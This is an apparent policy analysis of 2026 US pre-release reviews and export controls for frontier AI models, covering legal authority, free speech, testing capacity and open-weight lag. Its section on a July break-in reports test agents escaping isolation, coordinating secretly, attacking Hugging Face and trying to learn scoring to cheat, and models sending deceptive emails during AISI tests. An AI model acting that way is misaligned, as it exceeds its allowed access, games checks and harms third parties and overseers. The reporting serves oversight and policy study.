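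A model's answers do reach users, and export rules might cover a sufficiently dangerous one, because they apply to information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Banning all answers would also make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. More generally, Just Security has pointed out that the rules are designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A model produces new information on demand for people its developer may not be able to identify.

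Commerce's broadest and weakest claim is that access to the model is itself an export. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The rule on exports to foreigners inside the United States also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it.

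The government's best counterargument rests on distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough access lets a competitor copy much of what a model can do, providing access starts to resemble transferring technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court, because the rules exempt object code even though it can also be reverse-engineered.

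The government could instead rely on the president's emergency economic powers, which the Treasury has used to keep some cloud services from Russia. But the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials" from those powers, and that term might include a model or its answers.

Even if Commerce is right about all of this, its power covers only foreigners. A developer that can reliably check nationality could keep selling to Americans during a dispute, but it would lose its foreign customers and much of its foreign staff's work.

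### Free speech and the case that ended early

The digital rights group EFF objects to the controls on constitutional grounds. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be speech, which the First Amendment protects. It is less clear that this protects a model, because people write source code to express ideas to a computer and to each other, while a model's weights are produced by training and nobody can read them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. Courts have usually required clear standards and quick decisions for licences that restrict speech, and Anthropic had neither in June.

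EFF also argues that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for publicly refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court issued a preliminary injunction against those sanctions. A similar claim against the export controls would not require a judge to decide whether a model is speech, because Anthropic's public statements clearly are. But Anthropic would have to show that officials acted because of those statements, and the government would point to Amazon's findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the government's position harder to defend by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

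The First Amendment might protect OpenAI too, although it received only a request. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not use threats to suppress speech. A judge would consider whether OpenAI could reasonably have understood the request as a threat, and the letter to Anthropic two weeks earlier would be important evidence. This protection would apply only if releasing a model counts as speech.

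One lawsuit raised some of these questions but ended before a court answered them. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the 2018 act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

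So no court has decided whether answering a prompt is an export, whether Commerce can bar all foreign nationals from a model by letter, or whether the First Amendment protects a model's release. The next case could also end without a ruling. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an export-licensing appeal as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company's applications, and it vacated the lower court's judgment. Judges can make an exception to mootness for short disputes likely to recur between the same parties. Anthropic could ask for that exception because Commerce kept the right to reconsider, but the company may not want another fight with its regulator. Others might be willing to sue, but thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Ball asking who outside the AI companies would have legal standing to do so.

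This legal uncertainty favours the government. A developer can lose weeks of sales before a judge rules, while officials can lift a restriction before a court rules against them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) lists "closed-door pressure" alongside emergency export controls among the government's blunt tools. The pressure works even if the controls are unlawful, as long as companies cannot afford to lose sales while they challenge the controls in court.

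### What would settle the question

The clearest evidence that companies were free to refuse would be a developer releasing a covered model without a review and suffering no consequence. The model would have to be closed and obviously above the threshold, such as GPT-6 Astra, and the government would have to know that the company had declined the review. The evidence would be more convincing if the company were on bad terms with the administration. Observers would also need to wait some months, because officials could retaliate later through a contract or an unrelated investigation.

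A company may already have refused, since outsiders do not know which of the autumn's models the government reviewed. The company would have little reason to publicize its refusal, and officials would probably not want to reveal that a company had refused without consequences.

The administration has withheld documents that could provide an answer sooner. The seven-page framework may state what happens when a developer declines, and the messages about trusted partners may show whether a company ever gave a model to an organisation that officials had rejected. Even without publishing these, the administration could make refusal safer by promising that Commerce will not use export controls against a company for declining a review. The order's clause against compulsory licensing does not include that promise.

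## Can a review before release reduce the risk?

A review before release could reduce risk in two ways. Officials might find a problem that the developer then fixes, and trusted partners might use their early access to repair their software before attackers have a comparable model. The government has published no results from a review under the August framework, so the best evidence comes from tests that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made public in 2026.

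### What the published tests measured

In April, Mythos Preview took over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed the institute's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. Anthropic then supplied a newer version, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A review of the earlier version would have underestimated the model, so these results support the officials who asked companies for versions close to launch.

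Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. On its shorter tasks, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. In the simulated networks it allowed 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. An attacker who uses more computing might get more out of a model than the testers did.

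Tests go out of date quickly too. AISI estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer use them to find the model's limits. The NSA will have the same problem with its secret benchmark, and outsiders won't know when it has become too easy.

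*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's CAISI, covers an open-weight model from a Chinese company. One test uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the fix, and earns points for how far it gets towards a full attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, against 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a second test, of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. A threshold could separate those two models much more easily on the first test than on the second, so the choice of test may matter as much as the pass mark.

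CAISI (2026) finished this assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the model and published the results nine days later. A standard set of tests can therefore fit into 30 days, at least when testers can download the model and run it themselves.

### The government's capacity to test

CAISI does this work with very little money. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The think tank IFP considers $15 million too little for CAISI's tasks. Congressman Jay Obernolte said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI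 Standards and Innovation*.

CAISI has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But Transformer found that the companies' safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately. It also seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the June recall but to have had little influence on the decision.

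The NSA has more hacking expertise, but nobody outside the agency knows how many people it can spare for reviews. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Involving them would add time to a review that companies already want to keep short.

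Outsiders can check less of this work than they could in the spring. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter urging the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out in July, but in August Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

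### A break-in before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well several of its models could hack. It turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Thousands of AI agents, copies of a model working by themselves, each had a separate task. They were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but some did both and then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

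METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and their main motive seems to have been learning how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

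According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Agents left each other the first message on May 12, during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the activity was. The company discovered the agents' activity after a security alert on July 19.

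A review before release would not have covered this model, because OpenAI was not releasing it. The reported limits on staff access would not have helped either, because they apply only while the government has a submitted model. Even if OpenAI had submitted the prototype, limiting access to fewer employees would have changed little, because authorised employees were running a planned test. Only a ban on OpenAI running the model at all would have stopped the agents, and only until the review ended.

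GPT-5.6 Sol is a more revealing case because officials had been examining it for about a month. They cleared it for general release on July 7, a day before the agents set up the message board. Sol agents took part in the break-in, though *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that they accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The public version had safeguards that the internal test lacked. A government review of the version customers receive can therefore reveal little about how the developer uses the same model internally.

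OpenAI believes its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitoring it used in its investigation after learning what the agents had done. METR's investigators did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked. Monitoring was at least aimed at the right stage of development.

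Moving the tests to a government laboratory would not remove the danger. Nolan reports that in July, during AISI's own cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. A government that tests dangerous models needs the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI lacked.

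### How long a capability stays scarce

The August framework exempts open-weight models, so holding back a closed model keeps its abilities scarce only until an open-weight model matches them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on October 16 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capability.

Suppose a closed model is ready to launch on January 1, 2027. The government has it for 30 days, then trusted partners have it for 13, as with GPT-5.6, so the public gets it on February 13. With a lag of 6 to 7 months, an open-weight model of similar ability comes out between July 1 and August 1. The table also includes a four-month lag, the shortest of AISI's recent estimates.

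| Lag | Open-weight equivalent | Share of the lag used by a 30-day review | Share used by all 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 1 | 25% | 36% |
| 6 months | July 1 | 17% | 24% |
| 7 months | August 1 | 14% | 20% |

Even if the developer never released the model, the ability would stay scarce for only 6 to 7 months. After that, anyone could download an equivalent model and remove its safeguards. On these figures, only the government and its chosen partners can use the model for about a fifth to a quarter of that time. For the remaining months, the public can use the closed model too, and its safeguards have to keep attackers from misusing it.

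The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The lag stays the same. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months this summer, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
- Open-weight developers work at their own pace. If they train their models on a closed model's answers, delaying its release also delays them, which makes holding it back more useful.
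- Test scores reflect real danger. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on AISI's short tasks, but in the simulated networks it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind at long attacks.
- No other closed model catches up first, and nobody steals the weights. Some critics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) thought GPT-5.5 was already as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

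Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so by Epoch's estimate an open-weight model would match it between early October and early November. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, and AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon make a similar one.

In June, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from this that governments could no longer reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users. That is probably true in the long run, but several months is still enough time to fix a lot of software. Once the open-weight model is out, cost won't stop attackers from using it. AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost $46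 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models it resembled.

### Dangers outside a cyber benchmark

A head start helps against hacking because developers can use the time to fix software. It helps much less against biological misuse because nobody can protect a whole population from a new pathogen in a few weeks. A review for biological risks would mainly help by checking the model's safeguards, but under the June order, only cyber capabilities determine which models are reviewed.

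The government has some of the necessary expertise, including biological security experts at CAISSI, as CAISI is now called. CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it measured how willing the model was to help rather than how dangerous it was. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI released a benchmark for chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the unit. Officials could use such tests under the unit's existing agreements with developers, but the order does not call for this.

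Loss of control, where AI agents act against their developers' wishes and people cannot easily stop them, overlaps more with hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed hacking skills to get out of their test environment, so a cyber benchmark can identify models capable of something similar, but it cannot show whether they would try. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A test of skill alone would have missed this difference, because the model's skills were the same.

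### What defenders can do with a head start

A few weeks' early access is easiest to justify for widely used software. If a partner that maintains a browser or operating system fixes a flaw like those Mythos Preview found, every user who installs the update benefits, including small hospitals and banks that will never be trusted partners. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, and early access lets some of them start preparing sooner.

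But a fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them. On October 29 Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox browser fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so fixing many flaws at once can briefly make users less safe. Attackers don't need the best closed model for this, so holding one back offers little protection.

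The Hugging Face incident also shows how hard it is to keep up. By July 8 OpenAI had rebuilt the system its agents had misused, but the agents found another way onto the internet the same day. Three days later they were using previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. These agents were unusually persistent and had a lot of computing power, so most attackers will be slower for now.

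A 13-day preview therefore helps most with flaws that a partner can find and fix, and whose fixes it can deliver to users, within 13 days. A company that updates its own servers or sends out automatic updates can often do that, but a hospital with old equipment probably can't, even if the manufacturer is a partner. Slower organisations benefit more from the months before an open-weight equivalent appears, provided the closed model's safeguards hold. Early access is probably worth a short delay, but it cannot replace those safeguards or faster updates.

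### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be a record of when trusted partners found each serious flaw, when they fixed it and when most users had installed the fix. Researchers could compare the partners with similar organisations that had no early access. If the partners fixed many more flaws before the public release than the other organisations did, early access worked. If most fixes reached users only after the release, the preview was too short or included the wrong partners. The government could collect these dates through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse and publish totals without naming anyone.

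Officials could publish how often a review found a problem that the developer had missed and how often the developer then changed something. If ten reviews led to no changes, the models might have been safe or the tests might have been weak. To find out which, a second team could independently test some of the same models, and officials could check whether problems emerged after release.

It would also help to know when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview and whether successful attacks increase in the following months. A sharp increase would mean the earlier months, when few people had this capability, had been valuable. If the number of successful attacks hardly changed, either defenders had used the time well or the capability was less dangerous than officials feared. The partners' records would help determine which explanation is right.
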